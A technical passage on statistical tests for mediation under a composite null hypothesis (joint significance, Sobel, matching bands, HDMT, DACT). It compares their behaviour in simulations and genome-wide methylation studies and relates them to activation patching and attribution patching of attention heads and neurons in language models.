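Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, criticised a family of tests built by enlarging the rejection region of a likelihood ratio test. These included two that Roger Berger had proposed in 1989 for deciding whether two averages are both positive. One could declare both positive when the estimates were arbitrarily close to zero, and the other could do so even when both estimates were negative. Perlman and Wu argued that an observation right next to the null hypothesis cannot be significant evidence against it, whatever the test's error rate.

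The matching rule treats a result where T_a and T_b are both 0.05 the same as one where both are 1.96, although the second is much stronger evidence of mediation. When both statistics are 0.05, the best-fitting values of a and b with mediation make the data only 1.001 times as likely as the best-fitting values without it. When both are 1.96, they make the data 6.8 times as likely.

Some of the rule's rejections are more common without mediation than with it. For a component at the origin, the test rejects with both p-values above 0.5 in 2.5% of cases, compared with about 1.1% for a real mediator whose two statistics have expected values of 1. These rejections bring the error rate up to 5% without helping to find mediators of that strength.

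Perlman and Wu trace the disagreement to a dispute between Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. Neyman saw a test as a rule for making decisions, to be judged by how often it led to mistakes, while Fisher saw it as a way of weighing the evidence in a particular set of data. Perlman and Wu side with Fisher, but they also object on Neyman's terms. They point out that an enlarged test is not better in every respect, because it makes more false rejections than the original everywhere on the null hypothesis, even if its false rejection rate never exceeds 5%.

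Miles and Chambaz accept that at least two of these criticisms apply to their tests, the rejections near the null and the inconsistency between levels. They offer several ways to reduce these problems.

One remedy is truncation, in which the researcher chooses a distance d and never rejects if either statistic is within d of zero. Setting d = 0.1 removes the strangest rejections and loses little power. Raising d to 1.96 turns the test back into the joint test. Perlman and Wu did not say how far from the null a rejection has to be, and Berger objected in reply that no clear criterion for this distance exists.

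Another approach is to set a minimum effect size in advance and ignore any mediation below it, even if it is statistically significant. This suits networks well because a researcher can state the minimum in the same units as the output score. But it does not make the test's result better evidence, because a noisy estimate can exceed the minimum and still be compatible with no effect.

Miles and Chambaz also suggest a weaker reading of "reject". People usually take a rejection at the 5% level to mean that data at least as extreme as those observed would be rare without mediation. This reading holds for the joint test if "at least as extreme" means that both statistics are at least as large. For the new tests, a rejection means only that the procedure would seldom reject if there were no mediation.

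Miles and Chambaz used data on 128 patients to test whether a therapy for schizophrenia raises self-esteem by improving working memory. The p-value was 0.256 for the Sobel test, 0.115 for the joint test and 0.039 for the matching rule, so only the matching rule rejected at the 5% level among these three. It rejects only when the separate p-values for the two links fall in the same band. The larger was 0.115, so the smaller must have been at least 0.10. The matching rule therefore found mediation although neither link was significant even at the 10% level. The estimated indirect effect was 0.04 standard deviations of the self-esteem score, which Miles and Chambaz say may be too small to matter. The nearly similar test also rejected, but the tests designed for average performance did not.

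They think their tests are best suited to searches through many candidates, where a rejection only marks a candidate for closer study. This use is reasonable in a network, because checking a marked head takes only some patching runs. A published claim that one particular head mediates a behaviour would be much harder to defend if it rested on two p-values of 0.11.

### Guessing whether the component is at the origin

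Another way to recover power is to use the data to guess which part of the null hypothesis applies. *Efficient Adjusted Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type Confidence Interval for Mediation Effect* (Zhang, 2023) gives the simplest version. The joint test's p-value is the larger of two independent p-values. At the origin, it is below z with probability z², so its square is below z with probability z, as a proper p-value should be. Zhang's test squares the joint test's p-value if |T_a| and |T_b| are both below a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

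The threshold is √n/log n, where n is the number of prompts and the logarithm is natural. It grows without limit, so if a and b are both zero, both statistics will eventually be below it. But it grows more slowly than √n, so if a or b is not zero, the corresponding statistic will eventually exceed it. Zhang proves that the error rate approaches the level in all three cases of the null hypothesis.

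The theorem concerns a fixed component as the number of prompts grows, and convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose a = 0 and b is large enough that T_b has an expected value of 3 with 1,000 prompts. The table shows the error rates of Zhang's rule for independent estimates at the 5% level.

| Prompts | Expected T_b | Threshold | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4.6 | 21% |
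| 4,000 | 6 | 7.6 | 21% |
| 16,000 | 12 | 13.1 | 20% |
| 64,000 | 24 | 22.9 | 7% |

Zhang's test is the same as the recalibrated joint test, with its cutoff of 1.217, until T_b exceeds the threshold. The expected value of T_b exceeds it only with about 38,000 prompts or more. The test is also incoherent, because with 1,000 prompts it rejects for test statistics of 1.5 and 4.5 but accepts for 1.5 and 4.7.

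The adaptive bootstrap of He and colleagues uses a similar threshold to remove the two extra terms that make the ordinary bootstrap fail at the origin. If the statistics for both a and b are below the threshold, in the original data and in the bootstrap sample, the method keeps only the product of the two fresh errors. Otherwise it uses the ordinary bootstrap. The test rejects if the estimated product is outside the middle 95% of the resulting values.

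He and colleagues prove that this reproduces the right distribution both at the origin and away from it if the threshold grows at a suitable rate. They recommend starting with 2√n/log n, or using a second round of bootstrapping to choose the constant. The method gives a p-value directly, unlike the tests that fix a rejection region for one level, and it extends to groups of mediators and some nonlinear models. But with 1,000 prompts the recommended threshold is 9.2, so a component with a = 0 and a clearly nonzero b can easily fall below it. The method may then reject too often, as Roy and colleagues found in simulations.

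### Cancelling the unknown variance

Roy and colleagues estimate the spread of the Sobel statistic from the data, so they don't have to guess which case of the null hypothesis holds. In large samples, the statistic's distribution differs between the three cases only in its spread, which is half as large at the origin as elsewhere. They split the prompts at random into K groups, compute the Sobel statistic in each group, and apply a one-sample t-test to the K results. The t-test divides the average by an estimate of its standard error, so halving every Sobel statistic doesn't change the result. The test's null distribution is therefore the same at the origin as elsewhere.

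This test should also work better for components near the origin, where the threshold methods go wrong. If a = 0 and the estimates are independent, T_a is as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing its sign reverses the sign of the Sobel statistic. The K values are therefore symmetric around zero for every b. They may not be exactly normal, but a t-test is usually robust to that if the distribution is symmetric.

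The disadvantage is that each group is small, so the test can lose power. Roy and colleagues recommend about ½√n groups, which for 600 prompts means 12 groups of 50. A statistic with an expected value of 3 in the full data then has an expected value of only 0.87 in each group. The result also depends on the particular split. To address both problems, Roy and colleagues repeat the split 500 times and merge the p-values with the Cauchy combination test.

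This method converts each p-value p into tan(π(0.5 − p)). Without mediation, the converted value follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces so many extreme values that the average of its draws does not converge as more are added. A weighted average of independent Cauchy variables has the same Cauchy distribution. Correlation between the variables has little effect on the probability of very large values, which matters because p-values from different splits of the same prompts are strongly correlated.

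### Mediators in a known order

All these tests deal with a single mediator. A network has many components in a known order; for example, a head in layer 3 can influence one in layer 5 but not the reverse. Kundu, Chen and Song (2026), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, extend the subsampling test to mediators in such an order. In one of their examples, which all come from medicine, a mother's exposure to lead may affect her child's birth weight, which may affect fats in the child's blood, which may in turn affect the child's weight as a teenager.

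Suppose that in a network the pronoun can affect head A in layer 3 and head B in layer 5, and A can affect B. There are four routes from the pronoun to the output: a direct one, one through A alone, one through B alone, and one through A and then B. In medical data, researchers cannot separate the route through A alone from the route through A and then B without a further assumption that rarely holds. Separating them would require giving A its clean value on the way to the output and its corrupted value on the way to B, and no patient has both values. Kundu and colleagues therefore combine these two routes into a single effect of A. In a network, path patching can separate them by sending different activations of A to different destinations.

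In the linear model, the combined effect of each mediator is again a product. The first factor is the input's effect on the mediator with all earlier mediators held fixed, and the second is the mediator's effect on the output by every later route. For A, the second factor is its direct effect on the output plus the product of its effect on B and B's effect on the output. The null hypothesis has the same three cases as for a single mediator. Kundu and colleagues prove that the estimates of the two factors are independent in large samples, and they apply the method of Roy and colleagues to each product in turn.

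Kundu and colleagues' method measures something slightly different from patching. Suppose the pronoun directly affects only head A, A affects only head B, and only B affects the output, with every link of strength 1. The total effect is 1. Their method assigns all of it to A and none to B, because the pronoun has no effect on B once A is held fixed. Patching either head alone gives an indirect effect of 1, because the whole effect passes through both. The effects in their method add up to the total, whereas patching counts the shared route twice. A researcher using their test to find components that carry the behaviour would rule out B, even though overwriting B's activation would abolish the effect.

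The method also requires a complete list of the mediators that matter, linear relations between them, and error terms that are independent across mediators. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no order. Every head computes its activation from the same prompt, so an unusual verb or a long sentence can shift many activations at once, which makes independent errors unlikely.

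## Simulations and genome-wide studies: how the tests behave on data

The formulas for the tests' error rates assume large samples. To check how well they hold in ordinary samples, statisticians choose values for a and b, generate thousands of datasets from the two regression equations, and count how often each test rejects. David MacKinnon and colleagues compared 14 methods this way in 2002. *Testing for the indirect effect under the null for genome-wide mediation analyses* (Barfield, Shen and colleagues, 2017) made a similar comparison for studies with very many candidate mediators. According to Miles and Chambaz, both studies found that every method either lacked power in some settings or exceeded its level in others. The joint significance test did best overall in both, although Barfield and colleagues found a bootstrap test about as good in some settings.

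### Simulated trials agree with the formulas

Lee and Emsley (2025), in *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms*, simulated 10,000 clinical trials for each combination of a and b, with up to 191 patients in each of two arms. The table shows how often two of their tests falsely detected mediation at the 5% level. The last column is the joint test's theoretical false positive rate if every trial runs to its full size. This rate is 5% times the power of the separate test for the nonzero effect.

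| a | b | Sobel test | Joint significance test | Joint test, theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0134 | 0.0139 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0.0201 | 0.0495 | 0.0484 |
| 0.59 | 0 | 0.0366 | 0.0487 | 0.0500 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.0088 | 0.0363 | 0.0391 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.0443 | 0.0514 | 0.0500 |

When both effects were zero, the joint test rejected 18 times in 10,000 and the Sobel test twice. Theory predicts 25 rejections for the joint test and about one for the Sobel test, and chance easily explains differences this small. A third method draws values of a and b from normal distributions centred on their estimates and rejects if the middle 95% of the products excludes zero. It rejected 12 times.

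The joint test has an error rate of 1.3% when a is 0.14 but 3.6% when b is 0.14, because a trial of this size estimates b twice as precisely as a. An effect of 0.14 is 2.7 standard errors for b but only 1.4 for a.

Unusually, these trials stopped halfway if the treatment already had a significant total effect. With no effect, this happens in only about 3% of trials, so it barely alters the first row. Early stopping matters more when the treatment also has a strong direct effect. For a = 0.39 and b = 0.14, the joint test's power was 74% with no direct effect and 45% with a direct effect of 0.39, because 80% of the trials then stopped early, leaving only half the data for testing mediation. A researcher who keeps adding prompts only until the total effect is significant would lose power in the same way.

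Miles and Chambaz tested their own methods on much smaller samples of 50 observations, with 100,000 samples per setting. When both effects were zero, the matching rule and the nearly similar test of van Garderen and van Giersbergen rejected close to 5% of the time, as intended. At this sample size, cutoffs from the normal distribution gave slightly too many false rejections, and cutoffs from the t-distribution corrected this. In another setting, they fixed one effect so that its test statistic had an expected value of 1.4, then increased the other effect. The power of every test, including the new ones, levelled off just below 30%, which is about the power of testing the weaker link alone.

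### Why genome-wide studies expose the problem

DNA methylation is a chemical mark on DNA. Researchers usually measure it at CpG sites, where the base guanine follows the base cytosine. Smoking changes the marks at some sites, and the marks can change how active a gene is. A single chip can measure more than 800,000 sites (Lin, 2026, *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*). An epidemiologist can then test each site as a possible mediator between, for example, smoking and lung function. Each test uses the same exposure and outcome but a different mediator, as when a researcher tests every attention head on the same prompts.

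Most sites neither respond to the exposure nor affect the outcome. If a test's p-values are correct, those from sites without mediation are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% are below 0.05 and 5% are above 0.95. When both effects at a site are zero, the joint test's p-value is below z with probability z². In a study of 100,000 such sites with independent estimates, about 250 p-values would be below 0.05 and about 9,750 above 0.95, instead of 5,000 in each range. The test is just as conservative for a single mediator, but the problem can be seen only by plotting the p-values from many sites.

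Correcting for multiple testing makes the joint test even more conservative. The Bonferroni correction for 100,000 tests lowers the significance level of each from 0.05 to 0.0000005. The joint test then requires both p-values to be below that level, which has a probability of 2.5 in ten trillion at a site with no effect on either side.

Many geneticists instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the sites that a study reports. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most αj/J, where J is the number of tests. It then reports the j sites with the smallest p-values. This method also loses power if the p-values of the sites without mediation are too large.

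Having thousands of sites also provides a remedy, because researchers can use them together to estimate roughly how common each case of the null hypothesis is, even though they cannot tell which case any single site belongs to.

### Huang's composite test

Huang uses the product T_a·T_b as the test statistic and works out its distribution in each case. *Methods for large-scale single mediator hypothesis testing* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps.

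If a and b are both zero, the statistics T_a and T_b are independent standard normal variables, and the distribution of their product is known. Let F(z) be the probability that the absolute value of this product exceeds z. The p-value in this case is F(|T_a·T_b|).

If a = 0 and b ≠ 0, T_b is centred on an unknown nonzero number. Huang treats these numbers as varying from site to site, symmetrically around zero, with variance δ². If they follow a normal distribution, T_b for a randomly chosen site of this kind is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + δ². The product is therefore √(1 + δ²) times as spread out as before, and the p-value is F(|T_a·T_b| / √(1 + δ²)). The case where b = 0 and a ≠ 0 works the same way.

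The last step is to average the three p-values, weighted by how common each case is. Huang found an approximation that avoids estimating these shares. If a share w of the sites have a nonzero b, the variance of T_b across all sites is 1 + wδ², and when δ² is small, using this one variance for every site has nearly the same effect as averaging over the separate cases. The formula is

p ≈ F(|T_a·T_b| / sd(T_a)) + F(|T_a·T_b| / sd(T_b)) − F(|T_a·T_b|)

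where sd(T_a) and sd(T_b) are the standard deviations of the two statistics across all sites. Lai and Huang (2023), in *Genome-wide multimediator analyses using the generalized Berk–Jones statistics with the composite test*, point out that these can only come from a collection of similar tests, so the method cannot be used on a single mediator.

For T_a = 2.5 and T_b = 2.2, the Sobel test gives a p-value of 0.10 and the joint test gives 0.028. The composite test gives about 0.0013 if both standard deviations are 1, as they would be if no site had any effect.

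The approximation fails when the nonzero effects are large compared with their standard errors, which happens as the sample grows. Huang suggests checking that the variances of T_a and T_b across sites are below 1.5.

### HDMT: estimating how common each case is

High-dimensional mediation testing (HDMT; Dai, Stanford and LeBlanc, 2022) keeps the joint test's statistic, the larger of the two p-values, but compares it with a different distribution.

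It first estimates the shares of the three null cases from the p-values, using an idea of John Storey's. When a = 0, the p-value for a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while sites with a clear effect mostly have small p-values. Nearly all the sites where this p-value is above 0.5 have a = 0, so doubling their number estimates the total with a = 0. When both effects are zero, both p-values are above 0.5 a quarter of the time, so multiplying the number of sites where this happens by four estimates the total with both effects zero. Subtracting that total from the total with a = 0, and from the total with b = 0 estimated the same way, gives the other two cases.

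Call the estimated shares π₀₀ (both effects zero), π₀₁ (only a zero) and π₁₀ (only b zero), and let p_max be the joint test's p-value. When exactly one effect is zero and the other is large, p_max is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When both are zero, the probability of a value at least as small is p_max². The corrected p-value combines these:

p = (π₀₁ + π₁₀)·p_max + π₀₀·p_max²

In a study of blood sugar, Du and colleagues estimated that 88.4% of sites had both a and b equal to zero, 2.9% had only a equal to zero, and 4.0% had only b equal to zero. With these shares, the pair 2.5 and 2.2 has a p-value of 0.069 × 0.028 + 0.884 × 0.028², or about 0.0026, which is about a tenth of the joint test's p-value.

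HDMT also corrects for moderate sample sizes. If a is zero and b is not, p_max is small only if the test of b also gives a small p-value, which is far from certain at the strict thresholds of genome-wide studies. HDMT estimates the probability of such a small p-value for b from the data and multiplies the corresponding term by it, which lowers the p-value further.

HDMT ranks candidates in the same order as the joint test, because its p-value increases with p_max. In simulations where Du and colleagues knew which sites were mediators, they set each test's cutoff so that exactly 5% of its discoveries were false. The two tests then found the same mediators. HDMT's whole gain comes from how it sets the cutoff, so a researcher who only wants the ten most promising attention heads gets the same ten from either test.

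### DACT: averaging the p-values

The divide-aggregate composite-null test, or DACT, of Liu and colleagues also starts by estimating the three shares, by a different method. It then asks what the right p-value would be in each case. If b is known to be nonzero, the only question is whether a is zero, so the p-value for a is the right one. If a is known to be nonzero, it is the p-value for b. If both are zero, it is p_max². DACT averages them:

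DACT = π₀₁·p_a + π₁₀·p_b + π₀₀·p_max²

For the pair 2.5 and 2.2 and the shares from the blood sugar study, this gives about 0.0022.

The average is a valid p-value only if one of the shares is close to 1. Otherwise, it is not spread evenly between 0 and 1, even if each of the p-values in it is. DACT then estimates the distribution of its statistic from the bulk of the sites, assuming that most of them are not mediators. Du and colleagues warn that nobody has established how accurate this estimate is when none of the shares is near 1.

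### Where the new methods exceed their level

Du and colleagues simulated studies with 100,000 candidate mediators, repeating each study 2,000 times. They added their own method, which compares the Sobel statistic with a mixture of its two distributions, the standard normal and one half as wide. In the sparsest setting, 99.8% of candidates had no effect on either side, and the rest were split equally between the other two null cases. Miles and Chambaz reran this setting with 200 people per study and included their own matching rule. The table shows each test's false positive rate divided by the significance level, so 1 is ideal.

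| Level | Joint significance | Huang | HDMT | Sobel mixture | DACT | Matching bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 3.02 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 6.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.00 | 15.19 | 2.11 | 2.32 | 22.65 | 0.91 |

The last row shows the level that a Bonferroni correction would use. At that level, a correct test would make 0.05 false discoveries per study, or one in every 20 studies. HDMT makes 0.11, Huang's test 0.76 and DACT 1.1. Except for DACT, the methods that pool information across sites are reasonably accurate at ordinary levels, but all of them, including DACT, reject too often in the extreme tail, which geneticists use.

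An error of 0.2 percentage points in one estimated share can nearly double HDMT's false positive rate there. Suppose the estimate is that 0.2% of sites have exactly one nonzero effect and the rest have none. The HDMT formula then gives a p-value of 0.0000005 when p_max is 0.000225. If the true share is 0.4% and the nonzero effects are large, a site without mediation passes this cutoff with a probability of 0.00000095 rather than 0.0000005.

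Which method does best also depends on the mix of null cases. When Du et al. made the three cases about equally common, only HDMT kept its error rate to the nominal level in every setting. Huang's test got much worse as the sample grew from 200 to 1,000 people, as its assumptions would suggest. More generally, He et al. criticise methods that use the shares of the null cases for needing accurate estimates of them, and Huang's test for needing the nonzero effects to be weak and rare.

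The matching rule needs neither, since its error rate is 5% in every case of the null hypothesis. It also gains much less power.

### What the new tests found in real studies

Huang developed the composite test for a study of whether methylation carries the effect of socioeconomic adversity on body fat. The test found four sites at a false discovery rate below 20%, while the existing tests found none. At that rate, one of the four could well be a false positive.

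Liu and colleagues applied DACT to 484,613 sites in men from eastern Massachusetts in the Normative Aging Study, to find which sites mediate the effect of smoking on lung function. At a false discovery rate of 5%, DACT found 19. Miles and Chambaz reanalysed the data and found five of the 19 with the joint test and the same five with the matching rule. Earlier research had linked all five to smoking or lung cancer, but apparently none of the other 14.

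Miles and Chambaz doubt that the 14 are real, citing their simulation, in which DACT's false positive rate was 22 times the level. That figure is for a stricter cutoff than the one that applied here. With 19 discoveries, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is 19 × 0.05 / 484,613, or about 0.000002. In the simulation, DACT's false positive rate was 6.5 times the level at 0.00001 and 16.5 times the level at 0.000001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows for about one false discovery among the 19, so inflation in this range would mean between 6 and 16. This estimate is rough, because the simulated studies were smaller and may have had a different mix of null cases, but it supports the doubt.

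Du and colleagues tested whether methylation mediates the effect of education on a measure of average blood sugar in 963 people. Strong correlations between sites can produce spurious findings, so they kept only 228,088 sites that were at most weakly correlated. HDMT found three mediators, Huang's test found two of those three, and the Sobel mixture found none. The two shared sites remained significant whichever of the measured background variables the researchers adjusted for. However, an unmeasured factor could explain them away if its associations with education and blood sugar each amounted to a one-third increase in risk.

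The extra discoveries are generally vulnerable to confounding. Miles and Chambaz note that the new tests gain most when effects are small compared with their standard errors, which is also when a little confounding is most likely to mislead. In a network, this problem affects an estimate of b from a regression, but not one from patching.

The estimated shares can also vary with the method. Roy and Zhang (2026), in *Powerful large scale inference in high dimensional mediation analysis*, reanalysed data on 495 prostate cancer samples. They tested 69,602 combinations of a genetic variant, a methylation site and a gene to see whether the site carries the variant's effect on the gene's activity. HDMT estimated that a and b were both zero in 51% of the combinations. Roy and Zhang's own method, which models the estimates of a and b directly as a mixture of normal distributions, gave 39%. At a false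 discovery rate of 1%, HDMT found 137 mediators, a modified version of DACT found 180 and the new method found 187. It is not known how many of these are real, but in Roy and Zhang's simulations all three methods controlled the false discovery rate, and theirs had the most power.

### The same arithmetic for 144 attention heads

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads responds to the pronoun or affects the choice of continuation, and that the estimates of a and b are independent for each head. A test with its nominal 5% false-positive rate would produce 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives on average across all the heads. The joint test flags each head with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so it produces 0.36 on average. The Sobel test produces 0.013.

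The expected number of false positives rises quickly if some heads have only one of the two effects. If 20 heads respond strongly to the pronoun without affecting the output and another 20 do the reverse, the joint test falsely flags 40 × 0.05 + 104 × 0.0025 = 2.26 heads on average, and 2 of these come from the 40 heads with one effect.

For a search, the loss of power matters more than the low false positive rate. With a Bonferroni correction, each head is tested at a level of 0.05/144, or 0.00035, and the joint test requires both statistics to exceed 3.58. The next table shows the resulting power for a true mediator whose two statistics both have an expected value of 3. The last two rows use the HDMT formula without its correction for moderate samples, and assume that the researcher knows the shares exactly.

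| Test | Both statistics must exceed | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint significance | 3.58 | 8% |
| Matching bands | no single cutoff | 9% |
| HDMT, 10% of heads have one effect | 2.93 | 28% |
| HDMT, no head has just one effect | 2.35 | 55% |

The matching rule, which assumes nothing about the other heads, adds one percentage point. Knowing the shares could increase the power three- to sevenfold, but 144 heads may be too few to estimate them well. With Storey's method and independent heads that all have a = 0, the estimated share of heads with a = 0 has a standard error of 1/√144, or 8 percentage points. The standard error for the share with neither effect is 14 points, so a researcher couldn't tell the last two rows of the table apart. If 10% of the heads do have one strong effect and the researcher uses the cutoff of 2.35, the false positive rate for each head is six times its level.

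A study of gut bacteria suggests that the mixture method may work with a small number of candidate mediators. Hong, Chen and Tang (2023), in *PhyloMed*, tested the 99 branching points in a family tree of 100 types of bacteria. They estimated the shares from those 99 and used the same mixture as HDMT. In simulations, their test of whether any branching point was a mediator had an error rate between 2% and 4.5% at the 5% level, when they calculated the separate p-values by permutation. In data from 48 mice, they found two branching points that appeared to carry the effect of antibiotics on body fat, at a false discovery rate of 10%, while the Sobel and joint tests found none. But they designed their tests to be independent of one another in large samples, and tests of attention heads are not guaranteed to be independent.

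GPT-2 small has more neurons than heads, with 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which process each word separately between the attention steps. If the effects on both sides were zero for every neuron, the joint test would flag 92 on average, instead of the 1,843 expected at a 5% false-positive rate. With that many independent neurons, the standard error of the estimated share with a = 0 would be about half a percentage point. Neurons therefore suit the genome-wide methods better than heads do, provided the dependence between neurons is weak.

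Dependence between heads, or between neurons, changes how much the number of false positives varies but not its expected value, which is the sum of the individual tests' false positive rates. If all 144 heads always gave the same result, the joint test would flag none of them in 99.75% of studies and all of them in the rest, which still averages 0.36 false positives per study. Such dependence is a problem for methods that learn the shares from the data, since 144 heads that vary together carry much less information than 144 independent ones. Correlation between the two estimates for the same head, however, can raise the average itself, to as much as 7.2.

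Lin tested how dependence between sites affects a procedure that selects candidates with HDMT, then puts them into one regression and drops those that add little. In simulations with 1,000 or 5,000 sites, the procedure found more true mediators than three other methods but controlled false discoveries less well, especially when the effects on the outcome were weak and the sites were strongly correlated. Geneticists can reduce the problem by discarding sites that resemble their neighbours, as Du and colleagues did, but an interpretability researcher who discarded similar heads might lose the ones that mediate the behaviour.

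The comparison with genomics also depends on the number of prompts. Few heads are likely to have an a or b of exactly zero. Their effects can be treated as zero only while they are small compared with the standard errors, as many are in a study of 963 people. With 100,000 prompts, even a tiny response to the pronoun can give a large T_a. Fewer heads would then be near the origin, so the joint test would be less conservative and the new methods would have less to correct. The joint test would also flag more heads whose effects are real but too small to matter.

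Miles and Chambaz assume that the true mediators do not affect one another, which they say may often be unrealistic in genomics. In a network, heads in later layers take the output of earlier heads as input, so the architecture violates this assumption.

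## Intervention experiments: measuring mediation directly or in two parts

A researcher who can patch a network can test the average of the measured indirect effects, rather than estimating a and b separately as a geneticist must.

### The direct test

For prompt pair i, let D_i be the noising measurement, Y(x_i, M(x_i)) − Y(x_i, M(x_i′)). The direct test divides the average of the D_i by its standard error. Suppose a researcher patches head 10 in layer 5 on 400 pairs and gets an average of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.8 (invented numbers). The standard error is 0.8/√400 = 0.04, so the test statistic is 5, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28. The same test works for denoising, but the average then estimates a different quantity, because the two measurements differ by the interaction.

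None of the spread of 0.8 is measurement error, because the only randomness lies in which inputs and interventions the researcher samples (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). Accordingly, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define a component's importance as its expected effect over a distribution of prompt pairs. They find that the effect varies a good deal from pair to pair.

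The null hypothesis of the direct test is a single condition, that the average effect is zero. With a few hundred prompts, the error rate is about 5% regardless of why the average is zero. In a linear model without interaction, D_i = a_i·b_i, where a_i is the input's effect on the component and b_i is the component's effect on the output. If a_i and b_i vary independently from prompt to prompt and both average zero, the joint significance test rejects 0.25% of the time and the Sobel test almost never does. The direct test still rejects about 5% of the time because it uses the observed spread of the products. If every effect were a hundred times smaller, the average and its standard error would shrink equally, leaving the test statistic unchanged.

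So the problem that statisticians have worked on since the 1990s doesn't arise for someone who can patch every prompt pair.

### Evidence from two separate studies

The composite null hypothesis applies again when nobody has run the patching experiment. One team might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the pronoun from the head's activation, and find that it does much better than chance. Another might ablate the head (replace its activation with zero or an average) or steer it (add a chosen amount to its activation) and find that the output score changes. A reader of both papers concludes that the head carries the pronoun's effect to the output.

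This conclusion requires both a and b to be nonzero, so joint significance is the right test. The estimates of a and b come from separate samples, so they are independent, as the more powerful tests require.

Those tests would rarely help, though, because a probe tested on thousands of sentences can easily give a T_a of 30. With T_a that large, the joint test, the matching rule and the nearly similar test all amount to an ordinary test of b at the 5% level. The last two gain power only when both statistics are modest.

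A more serious problem is that both results can be correct without showing that the head mediates the pronoun's effect. Changing *he* to *she* might move the head's activation by 1 unit, while ablation moves it by 20. If the output responds only to large movements, the pronoun's effect doesn't pass through the head. The teams may also have used different kinds of sentences. Testing each link for significance cannot detect either problem. Patching avoids both because it moves the activation by exactly as much as the pronoun does, in the same sentence.

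Patching can also replace the probe. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) investigated which parts of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, carry the answer to an arithmetic question and which carry only the numbers in it. For each combination of six templates and four operations, they generated 50 pairs of questions with different numbers. They ran the model on one question, replaced a layer's activation with the one from the other question, and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the other question's answer. This is a noising measurement because they treat the question the model is reading as the clean one.

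Stolfo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The feed-forward layers around layer 20, at the last word of the question, had a large effect when the answers differed and a much smaller one when they matched. Roughly the same attention layers had the largest effects in both conditions. The researchers inferred that the feed-forward layers carry the answer and the attention layers carry the numbers. They measured effects on the output in both conditions, so they didn't need a separate study to infer what a layer encodes.

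### Attribution patching: one product per prompt

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt pair. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, is a cheap approximation:

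D_i ≈ a_i·b_i

Here a_i is the change in the component's activation, M(x_i) − M(x_i′), and b_i is the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes as the activation moves slightly from its clean value. If a neuron's activation is 1.5 with *she* and 0.5 with *he*, and the output score rises by 0.7 per unit of activation, the estimated indirect effect is 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7. For an attention head, whose activation is a list of numbers, the method multiplies each change by its own gradient and adds the products.

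Attribution patching takes little compute because a single backward pass, the computation used to adjust a network's weights during training, gives the gradients for all components at once. Each prompt pair therefore needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to cover every component. For 400 prompt pairs, that is 800 ordinary runs and 400 backward passes, whereas patching each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons separately at one word position would take 14.7 million patched runs.

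The estimate is a product of an a and a b, but the multiplication is done separately for each prompt pair. This gives one number per pair, and the direct test can be applied to those numbers as usual. The composite null hypothesis becomes a problem again only if someone averages the activation changes and the gradients separately, then multiplies the two averages.

Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching as a screen. The researcher ranks all components by their estimated effects, then runs exact patching on the top-ranked ones. This exposes any component whose effect the estimate exaggerated, but not one the estimate missed, because that component ranks too low to be patched.

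### Where the estimates go wrong

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses components. One is saturation. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes in the underlying score barely change it. Suppose the score is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If the head divides its attention between two words, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, while the actual fall is 0.88. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only from there on, which takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

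The other reason is that a component can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and these influences may have opposite signs and partly cancel. If they are 10 and −9, the true effect is 1, but a 10% error in the second makes it −9.9 and reduces the estimate to 0.1. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues remove the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires another backward pass for each layer. They report that, on one task, their improved method predicted denoising effects notably less well than noising effects, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

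Later work traced most of the error to the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect as the linear estimate plus a curvature term and a remainder. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes, and the curvature term grows with the square of the activation change. They found that the curvature of the whole path from a neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the neuron alone therefore miss most of the error.

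One comparison of attribution patching with exact patching covered 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One of the tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranks seventh on this task by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who used exact patching only on the top 20 components from attribution patching would not test it.

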